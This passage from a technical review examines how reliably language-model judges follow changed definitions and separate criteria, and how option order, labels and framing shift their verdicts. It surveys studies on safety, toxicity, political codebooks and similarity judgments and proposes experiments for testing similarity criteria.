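Alloula and colleagues found that judges' decisions were hard to change, while Casanova and colleagues found that a mismatched definition could change nearly a quarter of the labels. These results are compatible, mainly because the studies measured different things.

Alloula and colleagues knew how many verdicts should have changed and compared that number with how many did. Casanova and colleagues had no human labels for the same texts under the substituted definitions, so they could show that the labels moved in the right direction but not whether they moved far enough. If a narrow definition required changes to 40% of the labels, a model that changed 23% would be responding to the prompt but still changing far too few labels.

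The changes also differed in what they required of the model. Hate speech and offensive language are both common concepts in training data, so the prompt only had to switch the model from one familiar concept to another. The substituted definitions often included the other concept's name, which may have been enough to cause the switch. By contrast, few training texts are likely to treat all self-harm content as safe and all sexual content as unsafe, so following that definition requires a model to alter a concept rather than choose another one.

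Toxicity may also be a less settled concept than safety. What counts as toxic differs between a news site and a game, while AI companies' safety policies have much in common and developers train models heavily on them. This could also explain why GPT-5.4 mini changed most of its verdicts when Weng and colleagues replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, since both are familiar ways of judging safety.

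Differences between the models may have contributed, but the studies can't show how much because only Llama 3.1 70B appears in both. Neither study subtracted the noise floor from its count of changed verdicts, so some of the changes in both would probably have happened without a new definition.

### Evidence from political texts and sentence pairs

If trained concepts compete with definitions in general, the same thing should happen outside safety and toxicity. Political scientists have tested this with codebooks, which are written instructions for sorting texts into categories. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) assembles three sets of texts on protests, political violence and party manifestos to test whether models follow such instructions.

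In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions among the category names in these sets, so the definition of a march might appear under the name "rally". When Mistral 7B's answers matched either the original or the new pairing, they usually matched the original. On the protest texts, 55.8% of its answers matched the original pairing and 10.75% matched the new one. On the manifestos, 30.25% matched the original and 3.24% the new one, and most of the remaining answers matched neither.

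The most direct evidence that training is a cause comes from fine-tuning Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on human-labelled texts from each set. This increased agreement with the original pairing in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 4.6 to 29.4 points. But it reliably reduced agreement with the new definitions only on the protest texts, by 3 to 4 points. On the other sets, most of the answers that newly matched the original pairing had previously matched neither it nor the new definition. Training clearly strengthened the learned pairing but had less effect on how often the models followed the prompt.

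Solved examples could help when they matched the new definitions. On the political violence texts, Mistral's F1 score against the swapped definitions was 0.370 when the examples kept their original labels. It rose to 0.739 when Mishra and colleagues relabelled the same examples to agree with those definitions. A prompt with a new definition and old examples gives the judge conflicting instructions, so anyone who changes the criterion should update the examples too.

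Swapping names is a severe test because it gives a familiar word the meaning of another familiar word. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) compared swapped names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged an F1 score of 0.52 to 0.57 with neutral names, depending on how detailed the codebook was. With swapped names, they averaged 0.08 to 0.11. This fits the finding that judges follow safety rules better when the classes are identified by number. But the prompts still contained some of the original names, so conflicting instructions may have caused part of the drop.

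Of these tests, the closest to judging similarity is one in which Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) asked four older models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, they tried every way of swapping the three definitions. On a scale where random labels score 0 and perfect labels score 1, GPT-4's score fell only from 0.83 with the correct definitions to an average of 0.74 with the swapped ones. On posts about mental health, it fell from 0.35 to 0.17.

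If these scores compare the answers with the original labels, as the researchers' interpretation implies, a model that always followed the swapped definitions would average about −0.2 on the sentence pairs. GPT-4 scored 0.74, which would mean it mostly kept to the usual meanings. The larger relative drop on mental health fits the idea that definitions have more influence where a model's own concept is less settled.

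An unclear definition can make a judge appear to keep to its own. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for classifying how politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. Its original coders reached an agreement of 0.78 after several rounds of training, where 1 is perfect. Other people who had only the published instructions reached about 0.43. Some of the rules were apparently never written down, and a model can't follow those either. When Tai and Li clarified the unclear passages in this codebook and another, the errors they had traced to those passages became less common on new texts. Before concluding that a judge is keeping to its own definition, a tester should therefore check that people can apply the new one.

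### How far this applies to similarity

A prompt can change a similarity criterion in two ways, and the evidence suggests that the second is harder for a judge to follow. The prompt can select another familiar criterion, such as size instead of kind. This is like replacing toxicity with hate speech, and a judge should respond fairly well. Or it can redefine similarity, for example by stating exactly which differences between two documents count and how much. This is closer to the mixed definition of safety, and a judge may read the new definition as the ordinary concept.

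The limited direct evidence on similarity is consistent with this distinction. Models gave the size answer on many triads despite their tendency to match by kind. But Gemma 4 gave top scores to most documents with a swapped "and" or "or", although the rubric reserved those scores for complete equivalence. It may have done so because it failed to apply a detailed rule, rather than because a trained concept influenced it.

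If the word "similar" makes a judge use a concept it learned in training, leaving the word out may help. A prompt could ask which object is closer in diameter to an orange, instead of which is more similar to it in size. For a more complicated criterion, the prompt could describe two classes and ask which one a pair belongs to. Nobody has shown that this works for similarity, and the mixed results for safety are a reason to test it on conflict items first.

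### An experiment on similarity

A direct test would keep the items and rules the same and change only whether the prompt presents the task as one of similarity. Suppose that the reference object is a pumpkin and the options are a cabbage and an apple. The experiment could use three rules:

| Rule | Correct match for the pumpkin |
|---|---|
| Ordinary kind, as people use the words "fruit" and "vegetable" in cooking | Cabbage |
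| Changed kind, where anything with seeds inside counts as a fruit | Apple |
| First letter of the name | Neither, so this rule needs its own options, such as a pencil and a cabbage |

In one version, the judge would choose the object that is "more similar" under the rule. In the other, it would choose the object that belongs in the same numbered class as the pumpkin. Both versions should use the same rule text, which would avoid the weakness in the comparison between the safety and sorting prompts.

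If a trained concept of similarity is the obstacle, removing the word "similar" should help most with the changed meaning of kind. Judges need no help with the ordinary meaning, and the letter rule should work in both versions, as the ball-sports rule did for most judges. If a judge fails equally often in both versions of the seed rule, it may lack information about which foods have seeds. Adding that information to the prompt would test this. People should answer the same questions to check that the rules are clear.

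The experiment could also measure how much of the default survives an instruction. Let L be the log-odds that a judge picks the match by ordinary kind, which the tester can estimate from repeated runs or from the model's own probabilities for each answer. Across many triads, the tester would fit

L(with the rule) = λ L(neutral prompt) − γr

where r is how strongly the rule favours the other option and γ is how much weight the judge gives to the rule. If λ is close to 0, the instruction has replaced the default. If it is close to 1, the judge has added the rule to an unchanged default, and will fail mainly on the triads where its initial preference was strongest. The explanation based on trained concepts predicts a lower λ when the prompt doesn't mention similarity. Objects would have to vary in how clearly they fit the rule, since otherwise r would be the same for every triad.

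Researchers could test whether training is the cause by fine-tuning one copy of a model on triads judged by kind and another on the same triads judged by size, then asking each copy to use the other criterion. If each copy became harder to steer away from the criterion it was trained on, that would support the training explanation for similarity judgments specifically. Comparing a model before and after its developer's instruction tuning would also help, because all nine models that Casanova and colleagues tested had already been instruction-tuned.

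## Can a judge apply one criterion without mixing in others?

Judges vary widely in how well they keep criteria apart. OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, mostly keeps them apart, while some smaller judges give nearly the same verdict whatever the criterion. Even a recent model may choose between two criteria when the prompt doesn't say which matters more.

Suppose a judge compares letters to a newspaper, each of which has an argument and a style. It can fail in three ways:

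- It ignores a reversed criterion. One prompt asks which of two letters is more similar in style to a third, another asks which is less similar, and the judge picks the same letter both times.
- It lets an unrequested quality influence the score. Two letters make the same argument, one formally and one in slang. The prompt asks only about the argument, but the judge lowers the score because the styles differ.
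- It silently decides a trade-off. One letter shares the reference letter's argument and another shares its style. The prompt mentions both criteria without saying which counts more, and the judge names a winner without explaining how it weighed them.

Researchers have studied these failures mainly in judgments of quality, so applying their results to similarity is an inference.

### Reversing a criterion

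Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed a criterion and kept the answer the same. They used HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with clinician-written criteria for a good answer. For 1,000 conversations, they took answers written by Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and had Mistral 7B write the reversed criteria. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B judged whether each answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one.

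| Verdicts on the two criteria | Answers by Gemma | Answers by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One met, the other unmet | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Both unmet | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Both met | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Bagaria and colleagues expected every verdict to reverse, but only 16.8% did in one column and 32.2% in the other. Both columns are for the same judge, so they don't show that Llama follows criteria better than Gemma.

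Every verdict should have reversed only if Mistral wrote each new criterion as the exact opposite of the original. The exact opposite of "names the correct dose" is "does not name the correct dose", and every answer meets one of these and fails the other. But a model might instead write "names a wrong dose". An answer that mentions no dose fails both this and the original, so two "unmet" verdicts would be right. The researchers checked by hand that the criteria had reversed meanings, but a reversed meaning needn't be an exact opposite. Nearly all the missing reversals were pairs of "unmet" verdicts, so an unknown share of them may have been correct.

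The judge may also lean towards "unmet". Counting both versions of the criterion, it gave that verdict 91% of the time for Gemma's answers and 81% of the time for Llama's. Words such as "not" and "fails" were more common in criteria it marked unmet, and they are probably common in reversed criteria too.

A second experiment suggests that this judge was weak in general. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral write one answer that met it and one that violated it. Across 493 pairs, the judge was right about roughly 60% of the answers of each type, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of Mistral's answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, despite another check by hand. Still, a judge that often makes mistakes with a fixed criterion will also make them when the criterion changes. The low reversal rates are therefore poor evidence about larger judges.

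For similarity, a triad gives a cleaner reversal. Unless the two options tie, one is more similar in style and the other is less, so every verdict should flip when "more" becomes "less". But this only tests whether the judge noticed the changed word. A judge that always compares by topic would also flip every verdict, so the tester still needs conflict items to find out which criterion it used.

### When another quality affects the score

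Researchers noticed early that judges confuse criteria. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) altered short texts in 18 ways, each designed to damage one quality, such as grammar or agreement with the source. Human annotators helped establish which criteria each change should affect. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, an open model trained as a judge, then scored the texts on one criterion at a time.

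Some changes lowered nearly every score. In one example, the source said that other tablet brands were better than Apple, but the altered summary said that Apple was the best. This kind of change leaves the grammar intact, but it lowered GPT-3.5's average grammar score by 2.8 points, compared with 3.7 for the criterion it was meant to affect. Spelling mistakes lowered the grammar score by 3.7 points and the informativeness score by 0.6. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at noticing relevant damage but worse at ignoring irrelevant damage.

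Telling the judges to use only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. The confusion also remained when Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, which suggests that the judges were adding the requested criterion to a default idea of quality. This fits the account in which trained concepts compete with the prompt. The equivalent in a similarity test would be a judge that lowers its score for topic because one text contains a false claim.

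All three of those judges are old, and it's unclear whether stronger models still have the problem. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes work from 2025 in which judges still mixed criteria and larger reasoning models were more vulnerable. Tests on images and text, however, suggest that stronger models do better.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, asked 25 models to compare pairs of answers to questions about images. The criteria included completeness, factual accuracy and clarity for open-ended questions, and logic and conciseness for reasoning problems. Each prompt named one criterion, and human annotators also compared the answers one criterion at a time. On 315 of the 425 items, the annotators' preferred answer depended on the criterion.

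The best judge, o4-mini, matched people on every criterion for only 32.8% of the open-ended items. Ordinary errors can explain this low rate without severe confusion between criteria. The items had 3.3 criteria on average, and o4-mini was right on 69.7% of single verdicts. If its errors were independent, it would get a whole item right about 30% of the time.

A better sign of mixing is how often a judge gets both verdicts right when two criteria favour different answers, which is the same as the share of required flips it makes. If a judge is right with probability p under each criterion and its errors are independent, it gets both right with probability p². A judge that prefers the same answer under both criteria gets one verdict wrong. The table compares p² with the results.

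| Judge and task | Single verdicts right | Both right if errors were independent | Both right in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, open-ended | 69.7% | 48.5% | 43.1% |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 80.9% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, open-ended | 54.2% | 29.3% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, reasoning | 56.9% | 32.4% | 19.2% |
| UnifiedReward 7B, open-ended | 55.2% | 30.4% | 8.4% |
| UnifiedReward 7B, reasoning | 59.5% | 35.4% | 13.2% |

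The results for o4-mini are close to what independent errors would produce. UnifiedReward's results are far below that level, so it must often have chosen the same answer under both criteria. Small gaps from that level mean little, because the accuracy figures include criteria that didn't conflict.

UnifiedReward is a version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B trained to judge. On open-ended items with conflicting criteria, it changed its preference between those criteria only 16.5% of the time, compared with 36.1% for the original model. Training on overall preferences may have taught it to pick one better answer and stay with it. But R1-Reward, another judge built on the same model, changed its preference on 45.6% of these items, so training a model to judge doesn't always have this effect.

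Xiong and colleagues chose hard items by removing pairs where three strong judges agreed on which answer was better overall. Judges would probably do better on ordinary material.

### Do the stated criteria explain the overall verdict?

Prompts often list several criteria and ask for one overall verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a judge's own scores on the criteria predict that verdict. Four judges compared various models' answers to 500 difficult questions with answers from an early version of GPT-4. In a single response, each judge compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Every rating used a five-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better.

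The researchers then used a regression to predict the overall verdict from the five ratings. A second version added squares and products of the ratings, in case some criteria matter more in combination. The table shows the share of variance in the overall verdict that the better version did not explain.

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ 32B with reasoning | 51.9% |
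| QwQ 32B without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues put the average at about 55% and conclude that many judges don't carry out the rubric as instructed. The average is about 53% if each judge has equal weight and about 62% if each of the eight test configurations does. The differences between judges are more informative than either average.

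Some of the unexplained variance may come from judges following the prompt, which told them to consider how much each criterion should count for the particular task. A judge might reasonably give correctness more weight for a mathematics problem and style more weight for a poem, but the regression uses the same weights for every question. Suppose a judge uses only correctness for half the questions and only style for the other half, and the two ratings are unrelated and vary equally. The regression would leave 50% of the variance unexplained, even though every verdict follows exactly from the judge's own ratings.

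This explanation works less well if the ratings are highly correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the unexplained share in the example is (1 − ρ)/2, which is only 3.5% when ρ is 0.93. Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, but these may compare rankings of whole models. Ratings of single answers could be much less correlated.

The correlations don't prove that the judges confused the criteria, either. One set of models ranged from GPT-4 down to a model with 125 million parameters, which was probably worse on nearly everything. With models this unequal, even an accurate judge would find that the criteria usually agree.

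Unreadable ratings account for another part of the unexplained variance. When the researchers' program couldn't extract a rating, it recorded a tie. This happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's ratings without reasoning, but for fewer than 0.1% of GPT-4o mini's. These failures can't be the whole explanation, because QwQ without reasoning left about 60% of the variance unexplained in both of its configurations, although the failure rate was 5% in one and under 1% in the other.

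A low figure wouldn't prove that a judge keeps the criteria separate, because one general impression could already have shaped all five ratings. Someone still has to test whether each rating follows its own criterion. The same applies to a similarity judge that rates topic, argument and style before giving an overall score.

### Scoring criteria one at a time

One remedy is to put each criterion in a separate prompt, so that one rating can't influence the next. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested this with six inexpensive judges that scored Brazilian exam essays on five skills. It measured the halo effect as the correlation left between a judge's scores for different skills after a statistical model accounts for the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of each skill. Separate prompts cut the median halo effect from 0.31 to 0.16 and reduced it for five of the six judges.

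Less mixing doesn't necessarily bring the scores closer to people's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared separate prompts with prompts that contained the whole rubric. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of material with human labels, for 27 comparisons in total. The two formats were equally accurate to within 5 percentage points in 16 comparisons, and seven were inconclusive. The whole rubric did better in two of the remaining four, and separate prompts did better in the other two. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the two gains for the whole rubric, of about 6 points each, remained significant in the main analysis.

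Both gains were on essays by learners of English. The judges had scored these essays too harshly, and seeing the whole rubric made Luna and Gemini more lenient, so the gains may have had little to do with separating the criteria. Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. A halo effect among the human raters could also have favoured the whole rubric.

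The format did affect individual verdicts. Switching to the whole rubric changed 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 11.6% of Gemini's and 22.6% of DeepSeek's. On a sample that the researchers reran, switching formats changed more verdicts than a plain rerun did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. The researchers ran the two formats eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could also have contributed.

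Feuer and colleagues found something similar when they asked for scores on some criteria separately. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Separate prompts may therefore be unnecessary for finding the best model, but anyone who relies on the score for a particular criterion should check whether a separate prompt changes it.

*ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark whose criteria require professional knowledge, goes further by showing the judge only the answer and one criterion. It leaves out the question because the question might confuse the judge. This works only if the criterion makes sense on its own. A similarity prompt must include both texts, but it can leave out the other criteria and the purpose of the comparison.

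Separate prompts don't remove all mixing. Hu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both asked about one criterion at a time, and many of their judges still mixed criteria. A judge can react to a quality in the text even if the prompt never mentions it. In the comparison of prompt formats, splitting the rubric required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

### When the instructions don't determine a winner

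A judge can score every criterion correctly and still have no basis for choosing a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent value completion" for naming a winner anyway without stating the extra assumption needed. In the paper's example, the question is how to get to a campus. One answer gives two travel options and mentions the cost, and the other is shorter and recommends a single option. Each meets two of the four criteria, so the winner depends on weights that the rubric doesn't give.

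Let xₖ be the amount by which option A beats option B on criterion k, and wₖ the weight of that criterion. The overall difference is

D = Σ wₖxₖ

A wins if D is positive for every set of weights that the instructions allow, and B wins if D is always negative. Otherwise, the instructions don't determine a winner.

Suppose letter A scores 0.9 for similarity of argument and 0.3 for similarity of style, and letter B scores the reverse. If argument has weight w and style has weight 1 − w, then D, A's weighted score minus B's, is 0.6w − 0.6(1 − w) = 1.2w − 0.6. When w can be anything from 0 to 1, D ranges from −0.6 to 0.6, so neither letter wins at every weight. If the prompt specifies that argument counts at least twice as much as style, w is at least 2/3 and D is at least 0.2, so letter A wins at every allowed weight.

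Pan and colleagues first tested whether judges can follow a rule for such conflicts. They gave six open models the correct results of comparing two answers on each of five criteria, so the judges didn't have to score anything. The rule allowed a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, the judge had to say the result was undetermined. The prompt banned choosing the answer that won on more criteria.

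With reasoning switched off, all six judges were right whenever the answers tied or one of them won under the rule. But on 1,345 conflicts, the rate at which they named a winner ranged from 8.9% for Mistral Small 24B to 81.1% for GLM-4 9B. When the researchers swapped the answers' positions, the judges chose the same answer in 577 cases, and it was always the one that had won on more criteria.

Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. In a related test, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only two of 9,720 judgments of conflicts. Judges can therefore leave a trade-off undecided if the prompt specifies when to do so and reasoning is switched on.

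Without such a rule, even a much stronger judge often chose a winner. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read 200 pairs of answers with verified conflicts, each in both orders. It never named a winner when the prompt contained the rule. Without the rule, it named one in 176 of 400 judgments (44%), and in 119 of those it gave no reason for putting one criterion above another. The prompts also specified different kinds of output, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

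Naming a winner can be reasonable, since someone who asks which answer is better may want the judge to decide. But the user can't see which assumption decided the result. GPT-6.1 Sol stated its assumption more often in a smaller test with chatbot answers that people had rated. It did so in 29 of the 36 cases where it named a winner despite reporting a conflict.

Even when a judge follows a clear rule, its verdict can be wrong if the scores it applies the rule to are wrong. Pan and colleagues also used 23 pairs of chatbot answers on which four people had all found the same conflict between criteria. With the rule in the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 usable judgments. Each time, its scores showed no conflict, so it had applied the rule correctly to scores that differed from people's. A similarity judge could likewise pick letter A because it missed that letter B was closer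 in style.

People's scores differ too. Pan and colleagues applied the same rule to human ratings, without any model. The result contradicted a person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when they used that person's own scores on the criteria, and in 28.8% when they used the average scores of three other people. So a tester who collects ratings of argument and style from one group and ratings of overall similarity from another should expect many disagreements, even from a judge that combines the criteria perfectly.

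The writer of a similarity prompt can avoid a hidden choice between criteria by stating which one takes priority. For example, the prompt can say that style should only break ties between letters with equally similar arguments. If neither should take priority, the prompt can allow "undetermined" as an answer.

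## Can a verdict change for reasons other than the criterion?

A verdict can change for several reasons unrelated to the criterion. The options may have swapped places, their labels may have changed, the tester may have reworded the question, or the judge may be answering inconsistently because the choice is close. If the criterion changed at the same time, a tester can easily attribute all the resulting changes in verdict to the instruction.

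Suppose the kind prompt always lists the banana first and the size prompt always lists the tennis ball first. A judge that always picks the first option would have a following rate of 100% for both criteria and make every required flip, without using either criterion.

### Order, labels and framing in similarity tasks

The best evidence from similarity judgments comes from *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025). The researchers showed GPT-4 a reference set of five items, such as countries, and asked which of two other five-item sets was closer to it, without naming a criterion. They drew all three sets at random from the same list, so GPT-4 should have chosen each option about equally often.

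They wrote 32 prompts for each of 180 triads, covering every combination of five choices:

- whether the labels were letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *)
- which option got which label
- which option came first
- whether the question asked for the closer set or the farther one
- whether the prompt asked for an explanation

In this full factorial design, each option appears equally often in each position and under each label, so an unbiased judge would pick the first option half the time and each label half the time. A tester can therefore measure bias without knowing any correct answers.

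GPT-4 gave a usable answer to 5,447 of the 5,760 prompts. It picked the first option 63.2% of the time, and when the labels were letters, it picked B over C 74.3% of the time. Both biases depended on the rest of the prompt.

| Prompt | Picks the first option | Picks B over C |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which set is closer | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| Asks which set is farther | 56.4% | 68.6% |
| Asks for no explanation | 67.9% | 78.8% |
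| Asks for an explanation | 58.3% | 69.5% |

GPT-4 showed less label bias when symbols replaced the letters, picking % over * only 54.2% of the time. But its order bias increased, and it picked the first option 73.4% of the time, compared with 53.6% with letters. The most biased prompt was one that many people would write. It labelled the sets A, B and C in that order and asked which was closer, and GPT-4 picked B 91.7% of the time.

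Because of these interactions, keeping the options in the same order under both criteria isn't enough. Suppose a judge ignores the criterion but picks the first option 56% of the time under one wording and 70% under another. If the size match always comes first, the judge will seem to follow the size criterion more often under the second wording. If the judge saw each triad in both orders, it would pick the size match half the time under either wording.

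In another experiment, Brucks and Toubia used single words instead of sets and tested whether a change to the prompt would reduce the bias. Some prompts ended by telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random, some said that the user had chosen them, and the rest said nothing about them. If GPT-4 were assuming that people list the better option first, being told that the order was random should have reduced the bias. But the results were almost the same in all three versions, with GPT-4 picking the first option between 63.8% and 65.0% of the time and B between 66.0% and 67.3%.

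These averages also show how many verdicts must have depended on the layout. If each triad appears in both orders and the judge picks the first option in a share F of all runs, then

share of verdicts that change with the order ≥ 2F − 1

If the judge decides a triad by content, it picks the first option in one order and the second option in the other. Only triads decided by position can raise the first option's overall share above half. Over all three versions, GPT-4 picked the first option 64.3% of the time, so swapping the order must have changed at least 29% of its verdicts. The same calculation for the labels gives at least 33%. A tester who changed the layout along with the criterion could therefore find a high flip rate even if the criterion had no effect.

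Llama 3.1 and GPT-3 were biased too, but in different ways. Llama picked the first option 58.1% of the time overall, and 99.4% with its most biased prompt, which used symbols and asked which set was closer. Telling Llama that the order was random, or that the user had chosen it, made it favour the second option. Asking for an explanation reduced the order bias in GPT-4 but increased it in GPT-3, so a prompt that works well for one judge may work poorly for another.

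All three models are old, and the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023. Order and labels also probably matter less in a well-designed test of criteria than in these experiments, because the prompt names a criterion and one option clearly meets it. A tennis ball, for example, is closer in size to an orange than a banana is, whereas random sets of countries give a judge little reason to prefer either option.

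### Swapping the two things compared

A judge that scores a single pair can also be sensitive to order. Uprety and colleagues had models rate pairs of countries in both orders and found no human-like order effect in most combinations of model, wording and temperature. They list eight combinations that did show one, from five of the eight models, with at most two per model. In that list, Llama 3 8B appears only when asked whether one country "is similar to" the other, and Mistral 7B only when asked how similar the two countries are.

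All eight models still gave some pairs different scores in the two orders, but the differences usually weren't consistent enough to be significant over 21 pairs. A tester who compares the score for China and North Korea under one criterion with the score for North Korea and China under another could therefore mistake an effect of order for an effect of the criterion. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how current judges respond to a swap.

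### Judges with nothing to choose between

Removing any reason for a preference can also expose these effects. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* with three open models that judged which of two answers was better. The title refers to the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. The equivalent for a judge is a preference between two empty answers, two answers containing only spaces, or two identical texts.

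The two Qwen2.5 judges, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, called every such pair a tie, but Llama 3.1 8B preferred one side in 80 of 120 judgments. A judge like Llama could return normal-looking verdicts even if a bug in the tester's program left the options blank.

A harder test used 60 pairs of answers that contained the same required information in different words. The judges could call a tie, and the researchers showed each pair in both orders. The table shows how each judge handled the pairs.

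| Judge | Same text in both orders | Same position in both orders | A winner in one order, a tie in the other | Tie in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 96.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.0% | 53.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 8.3% | 35.0% | 56.7% |

Llama named a winner every time and nearly always chose it by position. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made no mistakes on the empty and identical inputs but chose by position on more than half of these pairs, so passing that first test doesn't show that a judge is free of order bias. On another 45% of the pairs, it chose the same text in both orders, probably because of a real difference in wording. That would be a mistake if the prompt asked only about content, but reasonable if style counted.

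These were judgments of quality, so it is an inference that judgments of similarity behave the same way. A comparable triad would have an orange as the reference and two tennis balls, one of them orange-coloured, as the options. A judge told to compare size should call the balls equally similar to the orange. If it always picks the first ball, position is affecting its verdict, and if it always picks the orange-coloured one, colour is.

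### When an instruction makes the judge more cautious

An instruction can also change verdicts by making a judge less likely to name a winner. Usami and colleagues gave the larger Qwen model a stricter prompt that required a tie whenever two answers differed only in wording, style or length. They tested this prompt on the pairs with the same information and on pairs where one answer contained more of the required information.

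| Pairs of answers | Original prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same information: names a winner | 25.8% | 0% |
| One more required element: picks the better answer | 94% | 50% |
| Five more required elements: picks the better answer | 100% | 100% |

On the pairs with the same information, the judge followed the new instruction. When one answer had an additional required element, the judge should still have preferred it, because the answers differed in more than wording. But half of its verdicts on these pairs were ties, and none favoured the worse answer. The simplest explanation is that the prompt raised the amount of evidence the judge needed before naming a winner, without helping it distinguish differences in content from differences in wording.

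A stricter definition of similarity might also make the judge answer "equally similar" more often without changing what it compares. A count of changed verdicts would include these new ties. The tester can distinguish extra caution from a change in what the judge compares by checking whether it switches from one option to the other on conflict items, since caution alone would only turn choices into ties.

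### Order effects that look like a refusal to follow

The order of the options can also hide a judge's response to a criterion. If a judge picks the first option whatever the prompt says, its verdict stays the same when the criterion changes, just as it would if the judge were keeping to its default. For example, in Uyar's unpublished manuscript *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, two older open models compared short biographies that were both true but differed in one fact, such as a person's field of work. The rubric first gave more weight to one fact and then to the other, so the correct choice reversed.

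Qwen2.5 14B judged 78.3% of the original items correctly, but only 49.8% correctly under all four versions of the rubric: the original, two rewordings and the changed one. Uyar inspected 50 of the failures and found that 34 were due to the order of the biographies and 15 were clear failures to apply the rubric. Telling Llama 3.1 8B more firmly to follow the rubric made its judgments worse, and it then picked the first biography 99.4% of the time.

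The results of Usami and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this. The model always picked the better answer when that answer had five more required elements, but only 61% of the time when it had one more. Position probably caused many of the errors on the one-element pairs, because the model chose by position on nearly all the pairs whose answers contained the same information. The 61% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model often misses a single element.

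However, order bias doesn't fully explain why judges fail to follow a criterion. In Uyar's experiment, the gap between Qwen's accuracy on the original items and its success across all four rubrics was 28.5 percentage points. On items where its choices didn't depend on the order, the gap was still 21.7 points.

### How far to trust a single verdict

Running both orders removes the average effect of position over a test, but someone using a judge to remove one duplicate document needs to know whether that verdict is reliable. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) studied this for panels of judges that choose between two answers by majority vote, in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* They collected new verdicts from five judges on two sets of material, using both orders and three rubrics (standard, strict, and one that asked for evidence first). For a third set, from the chatbot comparison site Chatbot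 Arena, they used existing verdicts from 17 judges in both orders.

They describe each judge's preference for answer A with the equation

log-odds that A wins = aq + b + δ + κ + ε

Here q is the panel's shared preference for A on that item, a is how strongly the judge responds to that preference, and b is the judge's general tendency to favour A. Changing the order or rubric adds a shift δ for the whole panel and a further shift κ for the individual judge. The last term, ε, is the residual.

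The equation shows why the same bias changes some verdicts and not others. If swapping the order lowers the log-odds of picking A by 1, a judge that was 62% likely to pick A becomes 38% likely to, and its verdict flips. A judge that was 95% likely to pick A is still 88% likely to pick it. Close calls are therefore sensitive to order as well as to random noise.

Comparing log-odds across items may help distinguish an order effect from an effect of the criterion. Swapping the order shifts the log-odds in the same direction on every item, away from the answer that used to come first. A changed criterion should favour A on some items and B on others, depending on which one meets it. If a new criterion shifts the log-odds towards the same position on every item, the judge probably isn't applying it.

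Ba and colleagues combined three warning signs into a risk score: a panel without a clear preference, judges whose confidence doesn't fit the rest of the panel's preferences, and verdicts that shift with the order or rubric. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are an item's percentile ranks on the three signs, from 0 to 1, then

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

On Chatbot Arena, the majority verdict disagreed with the human label on 34.3% of items. Among the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, where the verdicts looked most reliable, it still disagreed on 19.5%. The best of four simpler measures of the panel's uncertainty lowered the rate to 22.2%, so the risk score was only slightly better.

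Judges can also agree on a verdict that depends on the order of the answers. In one case from Chatbot Arena, all 17 judges chose the same answer, but the human label was for the other one, and the verdict was among the most sensitive to order in the set. Running more judges in a single order would not have revealed the problem, because judges can share the same bias.

Ba and colleagues count any shift between rubrics as a warning sign, which makes sense when all the rubrics should produce the same winner. In a test of whether judges follow a similarity criterion, the verdict may be supposed to shift when the criterion changes, so a risk score should count only shifts caused by swapped orders or equivalent rewordings.

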